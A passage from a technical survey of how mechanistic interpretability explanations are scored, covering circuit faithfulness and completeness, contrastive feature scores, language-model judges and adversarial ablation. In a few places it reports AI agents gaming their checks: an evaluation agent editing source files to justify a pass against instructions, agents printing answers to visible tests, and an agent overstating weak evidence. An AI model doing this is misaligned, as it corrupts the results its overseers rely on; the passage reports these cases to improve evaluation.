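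That argument assumes that the published circuit is nearly right, which is what a score is supposed to test. The search also now fits the replacement values as well as the circuit. A constant can't carry information about one specific prompt, but it can carry anything the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a name. Some of the improvement may therefore come from constants supplying information that the circuit should provide.

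Optimal ablation would also take a lot of compute to combine with ACDC, which would need new constants for every candidate circuit. Mueller and colleagues avoided this by fitting the constants separately and using them with EAP. On GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had a CMD of 0.30, no better than the 0.29 from mean ablation. But this is a weak test, because MIB evaluates every circuit with patches from altered prompts, which favours circuits found in the same way.

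### Completeness and minimality

A perfectly faithful circuit can still be half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical paths, *C*₁ and *C*₂, whose results feed an OR gate. Either path alone reproduces the behaviour, but the model uses both. They therefore require a complete circuit to keep matching the model as parts of both are removed. For every subset *K* of the circuit, the gap

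|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. If the proposed circuit is *C*₁, let *K* be all of *C*₁. Nothing remains of the circuit, while the model still works through *C*₂, so the gap is large and *C*₁ fails.

A minimal circuit needs every one of its components *v*. For each *v*, there must be some other part of the circuit, *K*, such that

|*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)|

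is large. The definition includes *K* because a component may matter only once its substitute has gone. In the circuit that contains both paths, removing one head from *C*₁ changes nothing until *C*₂ is removed too.

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test completeness only on a sample. Their circuit stayed close to the model for random subsets and for whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers. But when they built subsets one component at a time to make the gap between circuit and model as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete in some way they could not interpret. Every head passed the minimality test, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1%.

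They also tested a simpler circuit that leaves out the backup and negative name movers. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for their published circuit. A search that optimized faithfulness and size would have chosen the simpler circuit on both counts, even though removing whole groups of heads easily shows it is incomplete.

A cheaper test of completeness is to remove the circuit and see whether the rest of the model can still do the task. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, build this into their objective:

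loss = faithfulness loss + λ₁ × completeness loss + λ₂ × size

The faithfulness loss is low when the circuit gives the full model's answer. The completeness loss is low when the model without the circuit spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The method, DiscoGP, learns masks for connections and, optionally, individual weights. The table compares its connections-only version with ACDC on GPT-2 small.

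| Task | Method | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | ACDC | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| Indirect object identification | DiscoGP | 100% | 57.5% |
| Grammatical agreement | ACDC | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| Grammatical agreement | DiscoGP | 95.5% | 21.0% |

ACDC's indirect object circuit shows why the removal test isn't enough by itself. The circuit passes because removing it reduces the model to guessing between two names, but the circuit can't do the task on its own. Any circuit with one indispensable part will pass. Gupta and colleagues found that resampling GPT-2 small's first MLP nearly always changes the answer, so a "circuit" consisting of that MLP alone would probably do well on the removal test. The two tests can also disagree about which of two explanations is better, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation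 Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves for the equivalent tests on explanations that pick out parts of the input.

Yu and colleagues measure accuracy because they think logit difference and KL divergence measure the wrong thing. A few extreme prompts can dominate an average logit difference. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so a circuit scores worse if it moves probability from "the" to "her", even if it handles "Mary" and "John" exactly as the model does. They argue that a circuit for one task should not have to reproduce the model's unrelated behaviour.

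Accuracy has the opposite weakness, since it ignores almost everything about the output. A circuit that gives "Mary" 5% and "John" 4% counts as correct, although GPT-2 small gives "Mary" 49% on average. Accuracy also penalizes a circuit for reproducing the model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design prompts that repeat both names, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model prefers the wrong name on 23% of these prompts. A circuit that got every prompt right would fail to predict those errors, which a good explanation should do. It is therefore better to reward a circuit for matching the model's own answers, as DiscoGP's faithfulness loss does, than for matching the correct ones.

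ACDC's poor results are also partly due to the choice of ablation. Yu and colleagues replace removed signals with zeros, which they consider stricter than patching in signals from altered prompts because patched signals remain very similar to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 on indirect object identification. That concern is fair, but patching is partly meant to keep signals similar, by changing the names and preserving the rest. ACDC chose its circuits using patches, so they can fail a test with zeros because they omit connections that ACDC had no reason to keep.

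### Where the formal definitions go wrong

Niels and Iván, two researchers in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, constructed small examples in which the three criteria give odd results. In the first, a model needs component *A* and either *B*₁ or *B*₂. Normally *B*₁ fills this role and suppresses *B*₂, which takes over only if *B*₁ is ablated, as a backup name mover does. The circuit of *A* and *B*₂ is perfectly faithful, because testing it involves ablating *B*₁, which makes *B*₂ take over. A search that optimized faithfulness could therefore return this circuit, although *B*₂ does nothing in the intact model. The circuit the intact model uses, *A* and *B*₁, is equally faithful but fails the completeness test because it lacks the backup. Niels and Iván think it is debatable whether a complete circuit should include backups.

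In the second example, *A* does the whole task by itself. Two other components always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Zero-ablating just one of them makes the output completely wrong.

| Circuit | Performance | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *A*, +1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| *A*, +1, −1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The largest circuit passes every test despite containing two useless components, because the minimality test removes only one component at a time from what remains. A search that deletes connections one at a time would also stop at this circuit. The middle circuit counts as incomplete, and removing part of it would make it complete.

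Mean ablation would solve this case, since the average of a constant is the constant, but it would not help if the two components varied from prompt to prompt and still cancelled. Testing the removal of groups would catch the pair, but would require searching through subsets again. Whether the largest circuit counts as minimal also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If +1 and −1 count as a single component, removing it changes nothing, so the largest circuit is no longer minimal, even though the model's computation is the same.

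## Scoring an explanation by whether it tells similar features apart

Suppose a model has a hundred features that are active on plural nouns, each in a different setting. The description "plural nouns" predicts the activity of all of them fairly well, so it can get a good activation score for each one. But it doesn't help someone work out which of the hundred a circuit uses. Detection can't reveal this problem because it doesn't compare a feature's texts with those of similar features. A contrastive score measures whether an explanation, or a feature, separates its target from close alternatives.

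### Descriptive collision

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted how often features share a label, using features that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The 722 features have only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features share a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covers 101 features, spread over both models and four kinds of component.

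Picking out one of 722 equally likely features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits of information. A label that *n* features share leaves log₂ *n* bits undecided, so with *N* features in total

information in the labels = log₂ *N* − Σ (*n*/*N*) log₂ *n*

where the sum runs over the labels. For this dataset, the result is 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for (101/722) × log₂ 101 = 0.93 bits, a third of the shortfall.

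These figures probably overstate the problem for features in general. McCann pools features from different layers and models, but anyone who looks up a feature also knows its layer and model. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 span at least two layers. The dataset is also narrow, since the 15 most common labels all concern grammatical number or gender. Still, the annotators' notes show that the labels omit real differences. Some "plural nouns" features have notes such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts". McCann expects language models to give different features the same label even more often, but did not measure this.

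Some features may share a label because they are duplicates. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found sparse autoencoders in which separate features have nearly identical decoder directions. Requiring a different description for each of these features would reward invented distinctions.

### The discrimination score

McCann proposes two remedies. The one that takes less compute divides a description's detection score by the number of features that have the same description. If 101 features shared the description "plural nouns" and it scored 0.95 on detection for one of them, that score would drop to about 0.009. A search could avoid this penalty by rewording the description as "nouns in the plural", which no other feature has, and the score would return to 0.95.

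The other remedy, the discrimination score, compares a feature *f* with its *k* nearest neighbours, which are the features whose active texts overlap most with its own. For each neighbour *g*, the test uses texts *t*⁺ that activate *f* but not *g*, and texts *t*⁻ that activate *g* but not *f*. A judge reads the description *e* and estimates *J*(*t*, *e*), the probability that the feature is active on text *t*. The score is

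*S*(*f*, *e*) = (1/*k*) Σ P[*J*(*t*⁺, *e*) > *J*(*t*⁻, *e*)]

with the sum over the neighbours.

Suppose *f* is active on plural nouns in algebra and *g* on plural nouns in biology. Then *t*⁺ might be "The equations have two roots" and *t*⁻ "The cells absorb the proteins". Given the description "plural nouns", the judge rates both texts at about 0.9, and which rating is slightly higher is random, so the score is about 0.5. The formula counts an exact tie as a failure, so a score of 0.5 assumes that ties are rare or earn half a point instead. Given "plural nouns in algebra", the judge might rate the texts at 0.95 and 0.2, and the score approaches 1.

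The score depends on the neighbours chosen. McCann suggests using eight, with four pairs of texts for each. If "plural nouns" perfectly separates *f* from three neighbours that respond to singular nouns, but does no better than chance on the other five, which respond to plurals, it scores (3 × 1 + 5 × 0.5)/8, or about 0.69.

The definition also fails when every text that activates one feature also activates another. "Plural animate nouns" is the second most common label in the dataset. A feature that fits this label exactly is active only on texts with plural nouns, and a general plural-noun feature is active on all of those texts too. This pair has no *t*⁺, so the score is undefined even though the two descriptions clearly differ.

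The discrimination score is still only a proposal. McCann did not compute it for any real descriptions, and the best way to choose the neighbours is an open question.

### Harder negative examples

Another approach keeps detection but uses harder inactive texts, because random ones seldom reveal that a description is too broad, as the "stop" example showed. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose inactive sentences that resemble the active ones. They report that existing methods tend to produce overly broad descriptions, and that the harder sentences expose this bias. They also improve the descriptions by dividing them into separate components and refining them over several rounds.

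Hard negatives test whether a description covers text on which the feature is inactive, whatever other features do there, so they avoid the problem of one feature's texts lying within another's. For example, testing a "plural animate nouns" feature requires only sentences about plural objects as negatives, and a general plural-noun feature doesn't affect the test. But hard negatives don't guarantee that the description separates the feature from any particular neighbour. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how pipeline choices affect these scores, still used random negatives, testing each feature on ten inactive sentences drawn at random.

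### CE-Bench: comparing paired stories

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores a whole sparse autoencoder without descriptions or a judge. GPT-4.1 wrote five pairs of stories about each of 1,000 subjects. In one pair about computers, the first story describes an all-powerful machine and the second a device that can't add two numbers. The stories in each pair are meant to differ in a single attribute, so that a good sparse autoencoder will have a feature that responds to the difference.

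The benchmark averages each feature's activation over all the tokens in a story, which gives a list *V*₁ for the first story and *V*₂ for the second. It then computes

*C* = |*V*₁ − *V*₂|, with contrastive score max(*C*)

*D* = |*V*₁ + *V*₂ − *A*|, with independence score max(*D*)

where *A* is the average of *V*₁ + *V*₂ over all 5,000 pairs. The table works through three hypothetical features.

| Feature | *V*₁ | *V*₂ | *C* | *V*₁ + *V*₂ | *A* | *D* |
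|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Computing | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Common words | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The contrastive score of 4 comes from the success feature, which distinguishes the two stories. The computing feature determines the independence score of 5 because it distinguishes this subject from the others.

Features can have very different scales, so Gulko and colleagues apply min-max normalization, which rescales values to run from 0 to 1. The minimum and maximum can't come from a single list *C*, because its largest entry would then always be 1 and every autoencoder would get the same score. Gulko and colleagues don't specify which range they use instead. The final score is the sum of the contrastive and independence scores minus 0.25 times a sparsity term.

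Across 48 sparse autoencoders, this score ranked 77.3% of pairs in the same order as SAEBench's interpretability score, compared with 50% for guessing. The rank correlation was 0.71. Without the sparsity term, the figures were 70.1% and 0.55. Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement on these same autoencoders, so agreement on new ones may be lower. SAEBench is also an imperfect reference. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* recommends dropping two of its other measures because they failed several checks. Since SAEBench's interpretability score is an activation score, agreement with it doesn't show that CE-Bench detects differences that activation scores miss.

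CE-Bench also gave higher scores to larger dictionaries, which Gulko and colleagues attribute to better separation of concepts. Part of the increase may be a statistical effect, because the maximum of 65,000 noisy values tends to be higher than the maximum of 4,000.

### Finding features that separate prompts

A contrast can also guide the search for a feature that nobody has described yet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a second agent for this job. Given sets of prompts in different languages, for example, it looks for features that are more active on one set than on the rest. For each feature, a rank-sum test checks whether activations in the set tend to rank above those outside it. The agent corrects for the number of features tested, then drops features with small effects, measured partly by Cohen's *d*:

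*d* = (mean activation in the set − mean activation outside it) / pooled standard deviation

The minimum *d* of 0.3 is low. If activations were normally distributed, a random prompt from the set would activate a feature at that minimum more than a random prompt from outside it only 58% of the time. The statistical tests returned 571 to 3,394 candidates for each of five language families. A language model then screened them for relevance and kept 0.2% to 4.0%. For Arabic and Hebrew, it kept 6 of 3,394, so the language model did far more of the selecting than the statistical tests did.

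### How a search could game a contrast

A search that writes its own test prompts can make them too easy to tell apart. This appears to have happened in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's results for a feature that responds to informal French. One candidate description got a perfect detection score even though the feature was less active on the prompts meant to activate it than on the controls (*d* = −0.72). The scorer seems to have sorted the prompts by whether they fitted the description, which is easy when an agent has written them to fit or not fit. The agent's other measures lowered this description to fourth out of five. Nobody has shown a search learning to write easier prompts over time, or choosing distant neighbours to raise a discrimination score, but both are possible. Fixing the neighbours and test texts before the search begins would prevent both.

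The evidence that searches exploit surface differences between the texts is much stronger. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, studied features that researchers select by contrasting step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text. Reasoning text also contains more words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature for one of these words can separate the two sets. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the highest *d* and inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary text. This significantly raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features. The test is lenient because it counts effects as small as *d* = 0.2 and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words.

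They used a language model to examine 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, the model wrote ordinary text that activated it and reworded reasoning text so that it no longer activated it. None of the features met their definition of a reasoning feature. That definition is strict, and many features might still represent reasoning jointly, but the result shows that a high contrastive score is weak evidence that a single feature represents reasoning.

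Sparse autoencoders may encourage this error. In the simple case that Ma, Liang and colleagues analyse, where the feature directions are at right angles, the sparsity penalty λ reduces every entry by λ/2 and sets entries smaller than λ/2 to zero. Suppose a word such as "wait" contributes 1 in a single direction, while the reasoning contributes the same total length spread over 100 directions, or about 0.1 in each. If λ/2 is 0.3, the word's entry falls to 0.7 and nearly all of the reasoning's entries become zero.

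CE-Bench has a similar weakness in its stories. GPT-4.1 is instructed to leave the subject's name out of the description on which the second story is based. In the published pair about computers, the word "computer" appears only in the first story. A feature that detects only this word could therefore determine the contrastive score, although nobody has measured how often this happens.

Even a real difference in meaning may not affect the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared ways of selecting features in four language models. For every combination of model and task, ablating features chosen by a gradient estimate of their causal effect changed the output on new prompts more than ablating features chosen by correlation or rank tests. In an example picked after seeing the overall results, Gemma-2 9B completes "In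 Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

Guo and colleagues' evidence is about how features are chosen. The same problem could affect descriptions, but no one has tested this. For example, "plural nouns in algebra" would get a better discrimination score than "plural nouns" even if the later components that read the feature respond the same way to all plurals.

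### Tests on circuits

None of these studies tests a contrastive score on a known circuit. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando come closest, with a test on a published circuit in a small model trained on Python code with most of its weights forced to zero. Gao and colleagues had identified by hand four neurons that help the model close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The agent compared prompts from 16 categories of Python syntax and found two of the four, one for single quotes and one for double quotes. It missed the third because that neuron is active on both kinds and so doesn't separate them. The fourth depends on a signal that the agent did not measure. Comparing strings with other code might have found the third neuron, so what the search can find depends on the categories the experimenter chooses. The test also doesn't show how many of the other neurons the agent returned belong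 to a circuit.

Testing the discrimination score on known circuits would reveal other limits. In the Tracr program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", one MLP marks each x and a later attention head computes the fraction. Both are active on every text that contains an x and on no others, so no text can serve as *t*⁺ or *t*⁻, and the score is undefined. Using single positions instead of whole texts doesn't help, because the fraction is above zero wherever the MLP is active. Simulation could still tell the two components apart, because their values differ at some positions.

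## Scoring explanations with a language-model judge

An explanation of a circuit usually covers more than when each component is active. A good explanation of a name mover head, for example, would state what the head attends to, what it copies, and which other heads it relies on. No formula compares such an explanation with the head. An activation score would test only part of it, and faithfulness doesn't measure it at all, so somebody has to read the explanation and decide whether it is right.

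Agents now write more explanations than people can read. Haklay and colleagues' agent ran about 450 analyses of single components for one paper, making 6,382 calls to its experimental tools. A language-model judge can grade that much text cheaply, apply the same instructions every time, and recognize the same claim in different words.

Some judges compare the explanation with a reference answer, such as a published expert description. Others have no reference and assess whether the explanation is plausible or whether the evidence supports it. Researchers can use a judge with a reference to test an agent before relying on it, but a search on a new model has to use a judge without one, because there is no reference answer for a circuit that nobody has explained.

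### Matching published explanations

Haklay and colleagues tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuits. Two perform indirect object identification, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The others handle the greater-than task, acronyms, the colours of objects, and which object is in which box. The agent studies one component at a time. It examines where a head attends and which tokens its output favours, patches in activations from other prompts, and revises its hypotheses over 4.5 rounds on average. The judge, GPT-5, then matches the agent's description to the closest published description of a group of components in the circuit. The score is the share of components for which the judge picks the right group.

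This is easier than describing a component correctly, because a description only has to be closer to the right answer than to the others. The greater-than circuit has only two groups, the heads that find the starting year and the MLPs that raise the probability of later years. Knowing whether a component is a head or an MLP is therefore enough to identify its group.

For comparison, a one-pass system gave the same language model a fixed set of experimental results and had it write a description. The two systems did about equally well, and neither consistently matched the experts. Designing its own experiments may not have helped the agent, or the score may miss the benefit. In one run, the agent tested a name mover head on prompts about companies as well as people, and concluded that the head works only for human names. The published description doesn't mention this, so the finding doesn't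 affect the agent's score, whether or not it is true.

The published descriptions may also be wrong. Earlier researchers labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M (layer 2, head 6) a previous-token head, but on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. In the box-tracking circuit, researchers labelled 40 heads as fetching the right object. Over 500 prompts, one of these heads attended most to the right object only 2% of the time, and the output of another favoured a wrong object 66% of the time. An agent could lose marks for describing these heads accurately.

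### Recall without experiments

Memorization can also produce a match. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect object circuit, without tools or web access, it listed most of the published heads by layer and number, and gave their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, but less accurately. For example, it listed head 7.6, which isn't in the circuit, as an S-inhibition head.

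This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task during its analysis, most of the explanations avoided the paper's terms, and the answers still contained errors. On the box-tracking task, Claude replied that it didn't know the published circuit, but it often guessed a similar algorithm.

To see how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results by mixing each one with a shuffled copy of itself:

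corrupted result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Suppose a head's output gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. With α at 0.7, "Mary" keeps about 0.27 and a random token gets 0.63. On the indirect object task, accuracy hardly changed until α passed 0.7, then fell substantially. The fall shows that memory alone can't explain the agent's score. Accuracy may have held steady before then because the agent was relying on memory, or because it noticed that the right names kept appearing across prompts while the random tokens changed.

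### Swapping heads instead of judging descriptions

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs neither a judge nor a reference. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. One set of a head's weights determines where it attends (KQ, for key and query), and another determines what it copies (OV, for output and value). They swap each set separately and define the distance between two heads as

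*d*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD\_KQ + √JSD\_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. Here it measures how much the swap changes the model's next-token probabilities on 40 prompts from the task.

A good grouping puts each head close to the others in its group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

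Here *a* is the head's average distance to the rest of its group, and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, the head scores 0.5. The table gives the average score over all heads, which can range from −1 to 1. The last column is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and its agreement with the experts' grouping.

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best | One-pass, average | τ |
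|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The experts' groups beat random ones on every task, so the distance measures something real. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the experts. On Pythia there was no relationship. (The greater-than task is missing, probably because the experts put all eight of its heads in one group.)

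Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose among runs, which would make it a search objective. On the acronym task, the best of the agent's 15 groupings scored 0.30, almost twice the score of the experts' grouping. Because there were only eight heads to group, the higher score may reflect a real improvement or chance.

The score has two weaknesses as an objective. It doesn't depend on the descriptions, so switching the labels "name movers" and "induction heads" would leave it unchanged. It can also reward grouping heads by importance rather than function. Swapping two heads that hardly affect the output changes little, whatever they do, so a search could raise the score by putting all the unimportant heads in one group.

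### AgenticInterpBench: a judge with a reliable reference

Khan and colleagues take their reference answers from programs instead of published papers. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, covers 84 InterpBench models and labels 163 components, each with one of five roles and a sentence about what it does. In the fraction program, the first MLP, which marks each x, is an "indicator", and the later head, which averages the marks, is an "aggregator".

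The HyVE agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the model, with up to three hypotheses per component. It then assigns the component a role, describes what it does, and infers what task the whole circuit performs. Code can check the role, but the description and the task need a judge. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro separately grade each description as 0 (wrong), 0.5 (partly right) or 1 (right), and each account of the task as right or wrong. The benchmark keeps the lower grade. One description of the fraction head scored 0.5 because it claimed that the head attends mainly to the x's. The head attends equally to all positions so far, and the x's count for more only because of the marks it copies from them.

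Keeping the lower of two judges' grades would help a search even more than it helps a benchmark. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct explanations and rejects 95% of wrong ones, and an agent keeps writing explanations of a difficult component until one passes. If one explanation in 50 is correct, about 72% of those that pass will be wrong. Requiring a second such judge to approve as well lowers that figure to about 12% if the judges' errors are independent, but leaves it at 72% if they always make the same errors.

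To check the judges, two people graded 68 component descriptions and 40 accounts of the task, and Khan and colleagues again kept the lower grade. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who each pass half of all answers would agree half the time by chance, so if they agree 90% of the time, κ is 0.8. For the three-level grades, κ also counts near misses as partial agreement. Between the judges and the people, κ was 0.76 for descriptions and 0.80 for accounts of the task. Between the two people, it was 0.83 and 0.96. Each judge gave slightly higher scores than the other judge did to accounts of the task from its own model family, but both ranked the four models in the same order by those scores.

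The table gives HyVE's results with four language models. The last two rows come from people, who graded a sample of 17 components on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description grade (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
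| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Hypothesis follows from observations | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Experiment tests the hypothesis | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The role accuracies are less impressive than they look, because calling every MLP a "mapper" and every attention head an aggregator would be right 64% of the time without any experiments. Most of the MLPs in the benchmark are mappers, which transform each position separately, and most of the heads are aggregators. Good description grades are harder to get by guessing, and the best average is only 0.59.

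HyVE's main problem was testing its hypotheses. With the three strongest models, the hypotheses nearly always followed from the observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis. One plan for the fraction head was to ablate it and see how the output changed. That would show whether the head matters, but not whether it attends equally to every position or mainly to the x's.

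The judges' grades only partly reflect whether an agent tested its explanation. When Khan and colleagues removed HyVE's testing stage, its accuracy in describing the task fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini, but only from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4. They then compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 circuits, using the same Claude model for both. Each described the task correctly 77% of the time, although Claude Code intervened on the model being studied in only 15 cases. In four others, it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading that model. HyVE did better on the individual components.

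High grades on these small models may not carry over to a large one. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on ten components of Llama-3-8B that had come up in a study of how the model adds three numbers. They deliberately included some that look important from their output but have little causal effect. People judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini's, although Gemini had the highest description grade on the benchmark. Gemini often described a signal that only correlated with the answer as one that caused it. The test covers a single circuit, but a search on a real model could easily make the same mistake.

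### Checking the code and data behind a claim

A judge without a reference answer can still check an explanation against its evidence. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, which reads a piece of interpretability research with its code and data and reruns the experiments. It answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings hold for new data or another model. It does this three times, and an item passes only if it passes every time.

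One of its targets was an agent's replication of the indirect object study. The agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating a remembered conclusion. In another project, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as ablating random components. A judge that read only a confident summary could miss either problem.

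Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects, 20 by agents and 10 by people. It agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checklist items. It found 67 of the 87 failures the experts found and another 51 they missed. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent typically took less than half an hour on a project by an agent and about an hour on one by people. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the experts were three of the paper's authors and only one of them checked each project.

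The judge was weaker when it had less access to the code. One version read only the final report, and another could read the code but not run it. Their agreement with the experts averaged about 45%. Both tended to mark too many items as failed, so a judge that can't run the code isn't necessarily lenient.

In early runs, MechEvalAgent also sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes. A search that optimizes such a grade would need the same protection, since the agent that writes the explanation often also writes the code.

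### Searches that optimize a judge's grade

There is little direct evidence of what happens when a search optimizes a judge's grade for a circuit explanation. Neither HyVE nor the agent that Haklay and colleagues built receives its grades while it runs, so neither can learn which explanations the judge grades highly. The closest evidence comes from related problems.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, had coding agents design statistical models that are both accurate and easy to understand. Each model prints a text description of itself. A language model, GPT-4o, reads only this text and answers questions such as what the statistical model would predict for a given input. Code checks the answers. The agents could see 43 of these tests during the search, while another 157 stayed hidden.

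Some of the resulting models scored well on the visible tests and much worse on the hidden ones. Many of these models printed the answers to the visible questions, although the agents' instructions prohibited this. Replacing GPT-4o with another evaluator would not have revealed the problem, because any competent evaluator can copy an answer from the text. Most models did generalize, and after Singh and colleagues excluded the suspicious ones, scores on the visible and hidden tests correlated at 0.65.

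The evaluator and the printed descriptions also caused problems. When GPT-5.4 regraded one set of models, its scores correlated at 0.83 with GPT-4o's, but the score of a standard model based on decision trees fell from 0.53 to 0.15. Such drops often occurred because GPT-4o had guessed when the text didn't contain the answer, and had sometimes guessed right. Some of the best new models also printed a simpler equation than the one they used to make predictions, which made them easier to understand on paper but left the description incomplete.

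Judges can also give higher scores for wording alone. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer, outside interpretability, that rewrote an agent's prompt to improve its grades. The judge gave higher grades to rationales with certain technical terms, so the optimizer made the agent begin every rationale with a standard preamble full of those terms. The grades rose, although the preamble added nothing. The same paper reports that a judge tuned on a small set of cases agreed with human labels 80% of the time on those cases, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set. Khan and colleagues measured agreement on explanations that no search had optimized, so it may likewise fall once a search optimizes explanations for their judges' scores.

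Without a reference answer, a search can also produce vague explanations. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe which requests it refuses. A description earned a higher reward if language-model judges rated the model's actual responses as following it. In early attempts, the model often ended up giving "be safe" as its rule for everything, which fits almost any response. Explanations from natural language autoencoders also became vague when Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims throughout training.

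Pres and colleagues reduced the problem by asking for specific rules and by using eight judges with conflicting ethical views, since such judges should disagree about a vague rule. They then had a different language model read the rules and write requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards, so the rules became much better at predicting its behaviour. Some rules were still odd. In one published example, the model's rule for hate speech forbids instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives and the addresses of public figures. All eight judges accepted this rule as consistent with the model's willingness to assess whether university applicants from minorities would fit in.

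## Requiring an explanation to survive the worst ablation

An ordinary faithfulness test ablates everything outside a circuit in one fixed way. A search only has to find a circuit that works under that ablation, and pruning can even produce circuits that solve nonsense tasks. A stricter objective adds an adversary, an optimizer that looks for the most damaging way to ablate everything outside the circuit. An explanation scores well only if the circuit still works under the ablation the adversary finds.

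Suppose component *A* adds 4 to a model's logit difference, component *B* adds −4, and everything else adds 3. An explanation leaves out both *A* and *B*.

| What remains of *A* and *B* | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 + 4 − 4 = 3 |
| Neither | 3 |
| Only *A* | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Only *B* | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| All of *A*, half of *B* | 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 |

The ordinary test compares only the first two rows, so it detects no difference. An adversary would remove *A* and keep *B*, which would make the model prefer the wrong name. The stricter test therefore counts both components as important.

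*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of case to define mechanistic faithfulness. It requires every subset of components that includes the important ones to reproduce the model's output on any input. This test removes components other than the important ones, whereas Wang and colleagues' completeness test removes parts of the circuit.

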